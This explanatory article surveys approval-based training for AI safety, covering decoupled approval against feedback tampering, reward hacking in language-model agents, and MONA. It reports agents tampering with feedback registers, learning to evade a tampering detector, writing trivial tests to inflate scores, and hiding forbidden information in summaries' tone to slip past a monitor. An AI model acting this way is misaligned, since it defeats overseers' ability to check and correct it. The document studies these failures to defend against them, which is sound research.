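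Researchers have tested parts of this programme. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI published early experiments on iterated amplification, in which a team of humans and AI systems breaks a complex task into simpler ones. Farquhar and colleagues later tested one-step training with far-sighted approval. Researchers can use such experiments to test whether a training method works on a given task, but so far only argument supports the larger claim that people could stay in control of agents far more capable than themselves by repeating these steps.

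### Approval without the bootstrapping

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical AI systems that learn as the brain does, thinks approval direction may be worth keeping even if IDA fails. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he says he has never expected IDA to produce very powerful systems. Part of his reasoning, given in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, is that imitating people does not give a system their ability to keep learning. If such a system did keep learning, it would be because a surrounding program collected new data and retrained it.

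Without IDA, Byrnes needs another answer to the two problems Demski raised. A person considers several plans per second, or millions a year, so no human could inspect all the plans of a capable AI. The AI would have to consult a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute might be wrong. The present overseer also might not understand the plans. For example, someone who has never heard of the physics behind a new material can't judge whether an approach to making it is promising.

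Byrnes looks for clues in human pride. Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty, and has come to take pride in his own honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's praise, and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh disapproving of it, and the thought is unpleasant. Alex is therefore judging his plan by whether he predicts Hugh would approve of it now, even though he also cares about the approval he would receive later.

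Byrnes attributes this to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward, which makes people feel good when they think someone they admire would approve of them. The drive is his hypothesis, and other motives can outweigh it. If he is right, people already show that this kind of motivation is compatible with general intelligence. He does not claim to know how to build it into a machine safely. In a discussion of his earlier post *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, he said he had strong concerns that it would not work in a machine.

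One commenter on the 2026 post asked whether human approval has the same limit as Christiano's overseer. The commenter suggested that the most gifted people may prefer mathematics to philosophy because others can check a proof more easily than a philosophical argument. If so, the human example is not evidence that the limit can be overcome. Byrnes replied that his point was narrower: a physicist may behave honestly because of how they imagine a cartoon character or Jesus would see their behavior, although neither could assess a theory in physics. This explains how imagined approval could support honesty, but not how the imagined judge could evaluate technical plans.

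The same commenter asked what would correct an imagined judge whose standards drifted away from what is good. Byrnes replied that he was studying how such motives work and had no plan yet. Another commenter suggested that Alex's honesty might really be a way to keep Hugh's cooperation, since Hugh would turn against Alex if he discovered the trick. That commenter also worried that an AI might seek approval from other AIs instead of from people.

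Byrnes returned to the question of discovery later in 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which includes a debate between an imaginary pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught. A far more powerful AI might be so sure of escaping detection that it would never picture this. The optimist answers that people can care about the opinion of a fictional character, who can't catch anyone. The pessimist then argues that such pride lasts only with occasional real approval and disapproval, and that people with unchecked power often go astray. The optimist hopes that designers could find whatever makes people need these reminders and change it in an AI, but the pessimist doubts this.

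## Decoupled approval: learning when the agent can tamper with its feedback

An agent that learns from ratings can raise them by interfering with whatever produces or carries them. Uesato and colleagues proposed a small change to the learning algorithm that, under certain assumptions, removes the benefit of interfering even if the overseer never notices it. At each step, the agent takes one action but learns from the overseer's rating of another, which it picks independently. The researchers proved that this works for one simple kind of tampering and tested it in a simulated 3D world where agents could move the objects that stored their feedback.

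### True and corrupted feedback

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward always reaches the agent intact. Kumar and colleagues dropped this assumption in what they call a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of a task, with its states, actions and rewards.) In state s, the agent takes an action a and also sends the overseer a query k. The overseer answers with the true feedback, δ(s, k). Meanwhile the action changes the state to s′, and the agent reads the observed feedback:

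d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k))

The corruption function c describes what happens to the answer on its way to the agent. If the channel is secure, c leaves the answer unchanged. With approval feedback, the query names an action, and δ(s, k) is the overseer's rating of taking that action in state s. A "true" rating is one that nothing has interfered with, but it can still be mistaken.

The corruption depends on the new state s′ because the effects of the agent's action appear there. For a personal assistant program, the state includes the user's beliefs and mood, so coaxing the user into rating everything generously corrupts the feedback channel, just as a broken button would. The task also has a true reward, which the researchers use only to grade the agent.

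No algorithm can learn under every possible corruption function. If c replaced every answer with 7, for example, the agent would learn nothing about the overseer's opinion. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that tampering adds the same amount to every answer, whatever the query:

d̃ = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

A button that adds 10 to the agent's score would fit this assumption but still mislead an ordinary approval learner, which always gets feedback on the action it has just taken. This learner prefers the action with the highest sum of true approval and expected corruption. Suppose a bad action deserves 1 point less than the best one, but makes the agent 20 percentage points more likely to reach a state that inflates its feedback. The learner will prefer the bad action if the inflation is more than 5 points, since 0.2 × 5 = 1.

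### Asking about a different action

The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval has five lines:

1. Start with some policy parameters θ.
2. Observe the current state s.
3. Draw an action a from the policy, then draw a query k from the same policy without regard to a.
4. Carry out a, which leads to the state s′, and read the feedback on k, d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).
5. Update the parameters with θ ← θ + α · d̃ · ∇ log π(k|s), and go back to line 2.

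Line 5 applies COACH's basic update to the action the agent asked about instead of the one it took. If line 3 always set k equal to a, the algorithm would be ordinary approval learning.

Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. The overseer gives working a 1 and tampering a 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever the agent reads next. An ordinary approval learner reads 1 after working and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled learner that starts with a 50/50 policy in effect tosses one coin to choose its action and another to choose its query. The four combinations are equally likely:

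| Action taken | Action queried | Feedback read | Change in the preference for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | +0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | +5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | −5 |

The feedback averages 6 for queries about work and 5 for queries about tampering, a difference of 1, which is also the difference between the true ratings. The last column applies line 5 to a policy with a single parameter, the preference for work, with α = 1. The average change is +0.25, the same as if tampering had no effect on the feedback. For an ordinary approval learner, only the first and last rows can occur, and the average change is −2.25.

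The inflation cancels only on average. A single update can be 22 times as large as the average update, so a decoupled learner may need many steps before the direction becomes clear.

### Why the offset cancels

The proof takes the average update in a given state and splits the observed feedback into its two parts:

E[d̃ · ∇ log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k|s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k|s)]

The second term factors into two averages because s′ depends on the action a, and the agent chose k independently of a. One of these, the average of ∇ log π(k|s), is zero, which is also why COACH's trainer can add any amount that depends only on the state. Only the first term remains, which is the average update from uncorrupted approval. In ordinary approval learning, k and a are the same action, so the corruption depends on k and the second term does not factor or vanish.

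The proof holds even if the overseer doesn't recognise tampering, which matters because a capable agent might tamper in ways nobody had thought of. But the method only removes the bonus for tampering and doesn't add a penalty. If the overseer sees nothing wrong with an action that also corrupts the feedback, the agent has no reason to avoid it.

Decoupling lets the agent act without waiting for the overseer's answer, unlike human-in-the-loop approval. Christiano's approval-directed agents could also learn from ratings of actions they had not taken. Uesato and colleagues specify that the query come from the agent's own policy in its current state, so the overseer spends time on decisions the agent is likely to face. An earlier decoupled method by Tom Everitt and colleagues instead gave feedback on a random state.

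### When tampering raises only its own score

The same example gives different results if tampering affects the feedback in another way. The averages below again assume a 50/50 policy.

| Effect of tampering on the next reading | Average for work | Average for tampering | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to any answer | 6 | 5 | Work |
| Replaces any answer with 10 | 5.5 | 5 | Work |
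| Adds 10 only to answers about tampering | 1 | 5 | Tamper |

The proof doesn't cover the second case, but the learner still moves in the right direction. The difference between the averages shrinks as the agent tampers more, and disappears if the agent always tampers.

In the third case, decoupling can fail. If the agent tampers with probability p, feedback averages 1 for queries about work and 10p for queries about tampering, so the learner prefers tampering once p is above 10 per cent. An agent that starts at 5 per cent sees averages of 1 and 0.5 and tampers less over time, while one that starts at 20 per cent sees averages of 1 and 2 and tampers more.

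Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing, and concede that many real settings probably contain them. A message that puts a manager in a good mood may raise all ratings equally, and decoupling would cancel that effect. It would not cancel the effect of a message that persuades the manager that such messages are useful, because this raises the ratings of those messages in particular. The researchers suspect that decoupling still works if the agent rarely chooses self-aggrandizing actions, as in the 5 per cent case, but they have not proved it. A designer would therefore want to start training with an agent that seldom tampers.

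### A hidden link in Q-learning

Uesato and colleagues also built a decoupled version of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's rating and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each query, it moves the queried action's estimate towards the observed feedback. Drawing the action and the query independently is not enough here, because both draws depend on the same estimates, which change during training.

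Suppose the agent tampers 90 per cent of the time in the first half of training and 10 per cent in the second, and its queries are split between tampering and work in the same proportions. In the first half, feedback averages 10 for work and 9 for tampering. In the second, it averages 2 for work and 1 for tampering. Work scores 1 point higher in both halves, but most queries about tampering come from the first half, when all the feedback is high, and most queries about work come from the second. So over all of training, tampering averages 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 and work averages 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

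The solution is an importance-sampling correction, which divides each update by the probability of asking that query. Rare queries then count for more, both halves of training have equal weight, and the averages return to 6 for work and 5 for tampering. The researchers proved that, with this correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the differences between the true ratings.

In 100 runs of the work-or-tamper problem with random starting estimates, decoupled Q-learning's estimates favoured work for more than 80 per cent of the steps in 98 runs with the correction and 15 without it. Ordinary approval Q-learning's estimates did so in none.

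### Feedback that the agent can pick up

The main experiments used REALab, a simulator that Kumar and colleagues designed so that agents can tamper with any feedback they receive. Ordinary simulators deliver the reward directly to the learning program. REALab stores the feedback in a register, an object in the simulated world that the agent can push, carry or throw.

The usual register stores a number as the distance between two blocks along one axis. To record a new number, the simulator moves the second block, called the offset block, to the correct distance from where the first block originally stood. If the agent pushes the offset block, the next reading is wrong, but the simulator then puts the block back. If the agent moves the first block, every later reading is off by the same amount. This second kind of corruption is close to what the proof assumes, although Uesato and colleagues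 acknowledge that the simulated world does not fully satisfy their assumption.

In the Unlock Door task, the agent walks around a large room that contains small apples worth 1 point each. It can stand on a sensor to unlock a door to another room, where collecting a large apple earns 10 points and ends the episode. The best strategy is to collect the small apples before the large one. Moving the registers earns no points in the task itself.

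The feedback in these experiments came from a neural network, not a person. The researchers first trained the network on the task with secure access to the true rewards, then used its value estimates as the approval signal. Each action's rating was its estimated value minus the average over all available actions. The ratings included no deliberate penalty for tampering.

### Tampering rates and returns

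Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point. They evaluated every agent on the true reward.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward, for reference | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
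| Decoupled approval policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

The agent with secure reward gained nothing from the registers, so its 6 per cent presumably came from accidents such as bumping into a block. Decoupled policy gradient had the same rate. Decoupled Q-learning tampered less than half as often as ordinary approval Q-learning, but still twice as often as the reference agent, possibly because the correction works less well when a neural network makes the estimates. The proof covers only a table with a separate entry for each state and action.

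Most results are averages of only two training runs, each measured over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 per cent between runs for most agents, so the drop from 18 to 6 per cent is probably real. Returns varied by up to about 1 point, so the two policy-gradient agents did about equally well at the task itself. The difference between 78 and 84 per cent means little, because tampering rates for standard reinforcement learning varied by 20 per cent across three runs.

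### Why one-step learning helped so much

Most of the reduction in tampering came with the switch from standard reinforcement learning to ordinary approval learning, without any decoupling. The standard agent tampered in 78 per cent of episodes, and the two ordinary approval learners in 18 and 26 per cent. The approval learners received approval instead of reward, but they also looked only one step ahead, while the standard agent looked far ahead. The agents' routes suggest that this difference in how far they looked ahead explains much of the gap.

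The standard agent ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried them off. Walking to a register is rewarded only through the enormous readings that come afterwards, which a one-step learner does not take into account. The ordinary approval agents therefore collected apples as intended until their route happened to bring them next to a register. A single action could then inflate the feedback, and they picked the register up or threw it.

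One-step learning could therefore be enough on its own if all the opportunities to tamper lie far from the best route. That is less likely when a single action can do a lot. A robot that chooses arm movements needs many of them to reach and alter a register, but an office program that can issue an instruction such as "reorganise the customer survey" might corrupt its feedback with one action. Uesato and colleagues expect real approval-based systems to use such high-level actions because people find them easier to judge, and see this as a reason to add decoupling.

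A second task, Seek-Avoid, also suggests that the benefit of decoupling depends on the circumstances, since decoupling adds little if the overseer already disapproves of the ways the agent can tamper. The agent had to collect some objects and avoid others, and this time the researchers had trained the artificial overseer to avoid tampering. Standard reinforcement learning still tampered in 68 per cent of episodes. Both policy-gradient approval agents tampered in 1 per cent, with returns of 14.4 without decoupling and 13.7 with it.

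Decoupling made a larger difference in 1,000 small, randomly generated problems with ten states and four actions each. The corruption was larger than the rewards, and an agent counted as successful if it earned at least 80 per cent of the overseer's own return. Decoupled policy gradient succeeded in every problem, and the ordinary version in 35 per cent. The problems were designed to satisfy the proof's assumption about corruption, so the results confirm that the algorithm works as proved under that assumption but cannot show how often real tampering satisfies it.

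### Training against a detector

A more obvious defence is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on episodes labelled by whether the agent had tampered. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability rose above 50 per cent.

The detector performed well before an agent trained against it. It caught every episode in which a separate standard agent tampered. It also helped the agent with secure reward, whose tampering rate fell from 6 to 2 per cent with little loss of return. But when a standard agent trained with the detector in place, it eventually learned to tamper undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. The detector had been trained on examples of abrupt tampering, and this agent achieved the same result more gradually.

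The detector thus worked well on an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering but badly on one that did. If a detector has any blind spot, an agent can still gain reward by finding it. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend combining a detector with a learning method that doesn't reward undetected tampering. A developer could also use the detector only to decide whether a finished system is safe to release. Even then, if the detector stops reporting tampering during training, the tampering may have become harder to detect.

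### Replacing the artificial overseer with a person

The decoupled agents trained for about 100 million steps, although many reached their final performance much sooner. A person giving one rating per second would need more than three years without a break to supply that many ratings. Deep TAMER and Deep COACH learned simpler tasks from far less feedback, so decoupled agents might also be made much more efficient, but Uesato and colleagues did not build such a version.

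A person would also find a decoupled question harder to answer. Suppose an office assistant program emails a supplier to ask for a discount, and its manager then has to rate the alternative of cancelling the order. The manager can see how the supplier responded to the email, but has to imagine how it would have responded to the cancellation. With decoupling, most ratings are of actions that never happened, so the overseer has to predict their consequences.

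The theory assumes this foresight is accurate. In the experiments, the artificial overseer had already learned the task from the true rewards, which a developer would not have for a task that only people can judge. If a person consistently overrates some action, decoupling passes the mistake on to the agent unchanged. The proof is also about what the algorithm rewards during training and does not establish whether a neural network would behave the same way in new situations.

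Approval has an advantage over demonstrations when the agent can move the registers. Uesato and colleagues also trained agents to imitate a demonstrator whose actions were stored in a register as numbers. If the agent knocks the register and every reading rises by 1, the approval ratings keep their order, but each demonstrated action becomes a different one. Compared with secure feedback, returns fell to roughly half for DAgger and a quarter for plain copying. They attribute this largely to how their registers encode actions, so the result is weak evidence about imitation in general.

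### Reward training with language models

More recent evidence on plain reward comes from language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a 2017 set of small grid-based safety tests into text. Several tests have an observed reward, which the agent can train on, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted.

In one test, Tomato Watering, the agent should water tomato plants but can tamper by using a bucket that makes them all look watered. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden reward of 3.4. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both. The prompts described neither the goal nor the rewards, so GPT-5-mini may have used the bucket without any indication that this would raise a score.

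The training experiments are more informative, though they covered other tests. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on observed reward. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track but gets a reward for entering certain tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step on and off a single tile, much as TAMER-style agents that added up praise learned to go back and forth. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden reward of about 0, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps.

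In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut is always forbidden, but the observed reward includes the penalty for taking it only when a supervisor is present. Training raised the largest model's observed reward from about −62 to about 40. Its hidden reward, which measures behaviour by the designer's standard, also rose from about −62, but only to about 25. The researchers had to stop the largest model's runs on these two tests before training had fully converged.

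Çağatan and Zhao tried remedies including prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and an algorithm that assigned credit to individual steps, but none removed the problem. The models found a shortcut early that increased their reward and rarely or never tried the safer behaviour, so training had nothing better to reinforce.

The study did not test approval or decoupling. Decoupling alone would not fix Boat Race, because the reward rule itself gives points for the wrong behaviour, without any tampering by the agent. Using the same rule to score a different move would produce feedback with the same flaw. An overseer could correct it by judging whether each move helped to complete a lap.

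A later, related experiment by Farquhar and colleagues based approval on simulated outcomes rather than using independent queries, and reward hacking returned. They consider decoupled approval's assumptions stronger than those of their own method, which relies on one-step learning and an overseer's foresight.

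## MONA: one-step optimisation with far-sighted approval

Decoupled approval cancels the benefit of tampering only if the tampering raises all feedback equally. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind rely on one-step learning instead. In their method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), an overseer scores each action partly by how much they expect it to help later, and the agent learns to maximise that score alone. This turns the idea behind Christiano's approval-directed agents into a training procedure for language models.

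Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward so that it no longer encourages that behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for cases where nobody would notice, because people can't understand the agent's plan.

### Two rewards and a single step

An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later rewards. A MONA agent ignores the later rewards and maximises

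score(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

The first term, rᴵ, is the immediate reward, which is often zero until the agent finishes the task. The second, rᴬ, is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In practice, a single rating can cover both.

Invented numbers for the builder who talks a client into a shorter inspection checklist show the difference:

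| First step | Feedback on the checklist | Best feedback on the wiring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the full checklist | 5 | 8 (sound wiring) | 13 |
| Shorten the checklist | 4 | 12 (cheap wiring) | 16 |

An ordinary learner shortens the checklist because 16 is more than 13, but a MONA agent compares 5 with 4 and keeps the full version. The client only has to like the full checklist slightly better, and doesn't have to suspect anything about the wiring. If the client gave both checklists a 5, MONA would favour neither, and the agent's choice would depend on its habits from before training.

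Approval can come from human ratings, a reward model, a hand-written rule or another AI system. Overseers can take as long as they like to rate an action, because the agent can learn from the ratings offline, but they must not base a rating on what the action led to. The agent may explain its proposal before the overseer rates it, although this makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

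The paper analyses these incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive on a variable in the diagram if it could score higher by controlling that variable directly. According to an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, this incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through the variable, to something the agent maximises.

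An ordinary agent maximises total reward until the end of the episode. Its action affects one state, which affects the next, and each state affects a reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent maximises only the immediate reward and approval for the current step. According to Theorem 3.1, it has an incentive to control that reward, that approval and the state they depend on, but no later state or reward.

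Like any one-step learner, the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action, for example by flattery. The proof also assumes that later states don't affect the approval. If the overseer waits to see what happens before rating the action, this assumption fails, and the agent again has an incentive to control what happens.

The theorem also concerns what training rewards, which may differ from what the agent does. Aims or habits from earlier training could lead a language model to carry out a multi-step hack that MONA never encouraged.

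In principle, one-step learning doesn't have to make the agent less capable. If the approval equals an optimal policy's expected return from the next state onwards, the MONA score is the optimal Q-value, and the agent behaves optimally. If the approval is a less skilled overseer's own expected return, the agent still does at least as well as the overseer. For example, the beginner who tosses a coin for the first step in the corridor averages 7, and so would a perfect imitator. A MONA agent that used the beginner's values of 8 for stepping forward and 6 for stepping back would always step forward and get 8. Both results are proved for the task's reward, so they don't help if that reward is wrong.

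### Writing tests, then code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small tasks. In the first two, which used language models, both methods gave the model the same feedback at each step. The only difference was that, under ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback on the second step could also affect what the model learned to do in the first step.

In the first task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, each with an input and an expected output, and then wrote a program. A fixed copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but it wasn't told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score was the fraction of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program's score, so an ordinary learner lost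 little reward by writing worse tests.

The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement. They trained it on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner was repeating one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. This program passed every test and was eight characters shorter than one that sorted the list, which saved another 0.016 points. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary learner mostly wrote programs that always returned the same constant.

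In ten runs of each method, ordinary learning scored higher on the measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on high-quality tests that the models had not seen. The ordinary learner's tests began to cover fewer kinds of input before hacking was clear in the training curves. For example, on a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences.

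AXRP host Daniel Filan questioned this result in a 2025 episode with David Lindner, one of MONA's core contributors. Filan argued that a rater judging only correctness should score trivial but correct tests as highly as thorough ones. Lindner replied that equal scores would not push the model towards trivial tests, and the model did not start out writing them. He also suspected that the rater scored thorough tests slightly higher despite its instructions, much as a person might find ten identical tests odd without knowing what was wrong. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone.

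MONA's success here may therefore depend partly on a preference of the rater's that nobody specified. But the same rater scored the ordinary learner's tests, and its preference was too weak to prevent that learner's hack.

Single-step hacks were still possible. On the second step, a model could write a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Lindner said this sometimes happened, more often with ordinary learning than with MONA, and that the length penalty was meant to discourage it.

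### Loan decisions under a monitor

The second task used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor, again a copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, penalised any reference to nationality in the rewritten text.

The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. A model that judged by finances alone would average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a higher average was a sign that the model was using nationality.

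The ordinary learner exceeded the best score possible without nationality and almost never triggered the monitor. The tone of its summaries conveyed the forbidden information. MONA roughly matched that limit and also rarely triggered the monitor. To check the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the correct decision the same. The ordinary learner's score fell sharply, while MONA's hardly changed. The researchers ran each method five times.

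This shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden signal that a monitor misses, but the monitor seems to have had little effect on this result. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality. The model given ordinary training still left nationality out and signalled it through tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

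The MONA paper also tested whether the hack needed two steps by giving the ordinary learner's summaries to a separate, untrained copy of the model and comparing its decisions with the learner's own. Early in training the difference was small, so the summaries were enough to sway a reader that had not learned any private code. Later the learner did much better than the untrained copy, which suggests that its two steps had become coordinated.

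Filan asked why MONA didn't learn the same hack by accident. He suggested that the first step might leave traces of nationality in the summary without any incentive to, and the second step would have an incentive to use them. Lindner thought this could happen with stronger training, especially since the model had to convey only one of two nationalities. He thought it less likely when a hack depends on more information.

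### Blocking the camera

The third task allowed for longer plans. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point for every box in the hole and loses 0.01 points per step, so it has a reason to cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The second box earns as many points as 100 steps lose, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so cheating always increases the total reward if there is time to finish.

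For this task, the researchers added a separate approval signal. They trained a policy to push in only one box, and set the approval for each action to that policy's expected return after the action. Because this policy would not exploit a blocked camera, blocking the camera earned no extra approval.

They trained neural networks ten times with each method, using PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. In the data they released, ordinary learning ended with reward hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and MONA in 0 per cent, as Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

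MONA also worked on an agent that already hacked every time. The agent learned to push in a single box in about as many training steps as a new agent needed. So MONA can remove a hack the agent has already found, as well as make the agent less likely to find one.

### Looking a few steps ahead

A designer can also choose a method between MONA and ordinary learning. In M-step MONA, the agent at step i maximises

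rᴵ(i) + γ·rᴵ(i+1) + … + γᴹ·rᴵ(i+M) + rᴬ(i+M+1).

The agent itself plans for rewards within a short horizon, and the approval covers everything after that. The agent gives no weight to rewards beyond the horizon, whereas a discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards gradually. Rewards beyond the horizon can still influence the agent indirectly, because they affect how it learns to act at later steps within the horizon.

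In the camera task, a horizon of one step was enough for the intended behaviour when the approval was accurate. Hacking appeared once the horizon was long enough to include both blocking the camera and the reward for doing so. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it still succeeded without hacking over a range of horizons. Lindner recalled this range as something like 5 to 15 steps, and said he was surprised by how little the errors mattered.

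Random errors are a mild test because human overseers tend to repeat the same mistakes. Lindner thought that systematic errors could be a bigger problem if they favoured the first steps of a hack. In the camera task, very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval, although without approval the agent again needed a longer horizon to learn the task.

A shorter horizon isn't always safer, nor a longer one always more capable. Lindner illustrated this with two paths that have rewards roughly like these:

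| Path | Rewards | Sum after 1 step | Sum after 2 steps | Sum after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1, −10, 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1, 10, −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

By luck, a one-step agent takes the upper path and ends up with 91, while a two-step agent takes the lower path and ends up with −91. A one-step agent could likewise begin a multi-step reward hack if the first step happened to score well. Farquhar and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, but because it is possible, they could not prove that MONA rules out every multi-step hack.

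### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer might try to improve the approval by checking what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen model (one that training did not change) and used the reward for that model's loan decision as the approval for the summary. They still trained each step only on its own feedback.

Reward hacking came back, as the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen decision-maker. Changing the applicant's nationality again changed the results. One-step learning had removed the model's incentive to cooperate with its future self, but the model now had an incentive to influence the frozen decision-maker.

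The paper describes six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer rates an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after it | Rejects good plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Misses benefits that the overseer can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may expect a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
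| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and calculates as ordinary learning would | Is the same as ordinary learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they regard the feedback in their main experiments as an example. It is less restrictive than the first because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have carried out. The third method could fail in the loan task if traders in a prediction market noticed the hidden signal and bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why the traders expected a high reward.

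The frozen-model experiment illustrates the fourth method's weakness. The rest of the ranking is based on argument, and the researchers left others to test the whole range in a realistic task. Outcome-based feedback also has benefits, particularly against single-step hacks such as flattery, but the researchers consider foresight safer for systems more capable than people.

### Learning the approval from examples

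The approval in the camera task came from a policy that already produced the right behaviour, and a real overseer would not have such a policy. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier predicted the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and another predicted the probability that it was part of a hack. The agent's approval was the first probability minus the second.

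| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, not from new full-length training runs. In the third row, the agent hardly ever hacked or completed the intended task, and its average true return was −0.363. If the original step penalty applied, an agent that wandered for all 50 steps without scoring would get −0.5, so this agent probably did that in most episodes.

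Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. None of the learned-approval runs lasted more than 3,072 steps, and most settings had only one run. Longer training could have made the agent competent or brought hacking back. The classifiers might also have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour.

The second classifier also makes this a less direct test of MONA's main claim, because it had learned from examples to recognise hacking, and MONA is supposed to help when the overseer cannot recognise it. The experiment mainly shows that the quality of the approval matters a great deal, and others can use its code for longer runs.

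### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued against one-step training in the essay *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), several years before MONA. He pointed out that any approval function M can be turned into a reward function that makes the same behaviour optimal for an ordinary learner:

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. In the corridor, with γ = 1, the approval for stepping forward is 8 and the best approval in the next cell is 9, so the reward is 8 − 9 = −1. Stepping back has an approval of 6 and leads to a cell where the best approval is 7, so its reward is also −1. Both match the corridor's original rewards. Ngo concluded that one-step training has no special advantage, because an ordinary learner with the right reward would learn the same thing.

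He also argued that an agent trained with one-step optimisation may still think further ahead, because it may have to work out long-term consequences to predict a far-sighted overseer's approval. The overseer has a harder job than an ordinary trainer. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can give it a reward of 0 at first and a positive reward when a good reply arrives, but the overseer has to judge the email straight away.

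Rohin Shah, who later became MONA's senior author, agreed that one-step training doesn't guarantee short-sighted thinking. He defended it because he thought a small mistake in approval was much less likely to encourage a disaster than a small mistake in reward. If a reward function gives an agent points for collecting berries, the agent may earn the most by taking over the world to collect more of them. An approver who also wanted berries would presumably object to the first steps of such a plan.

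Ngo replied that an approver who judges actions by how many berries they will bring would also approve of gaining power, since power helps to collect berries. If the approver would notice and reject such a plan, a person giving rewards could also notice and penalise it. The disagreement depends largely on whether people can judge an action without just estimating how good its results will be. Shah thought they could, especially with help from AI assistants, whereas Ngo expected that training a very capable agent would require them to focus on results.

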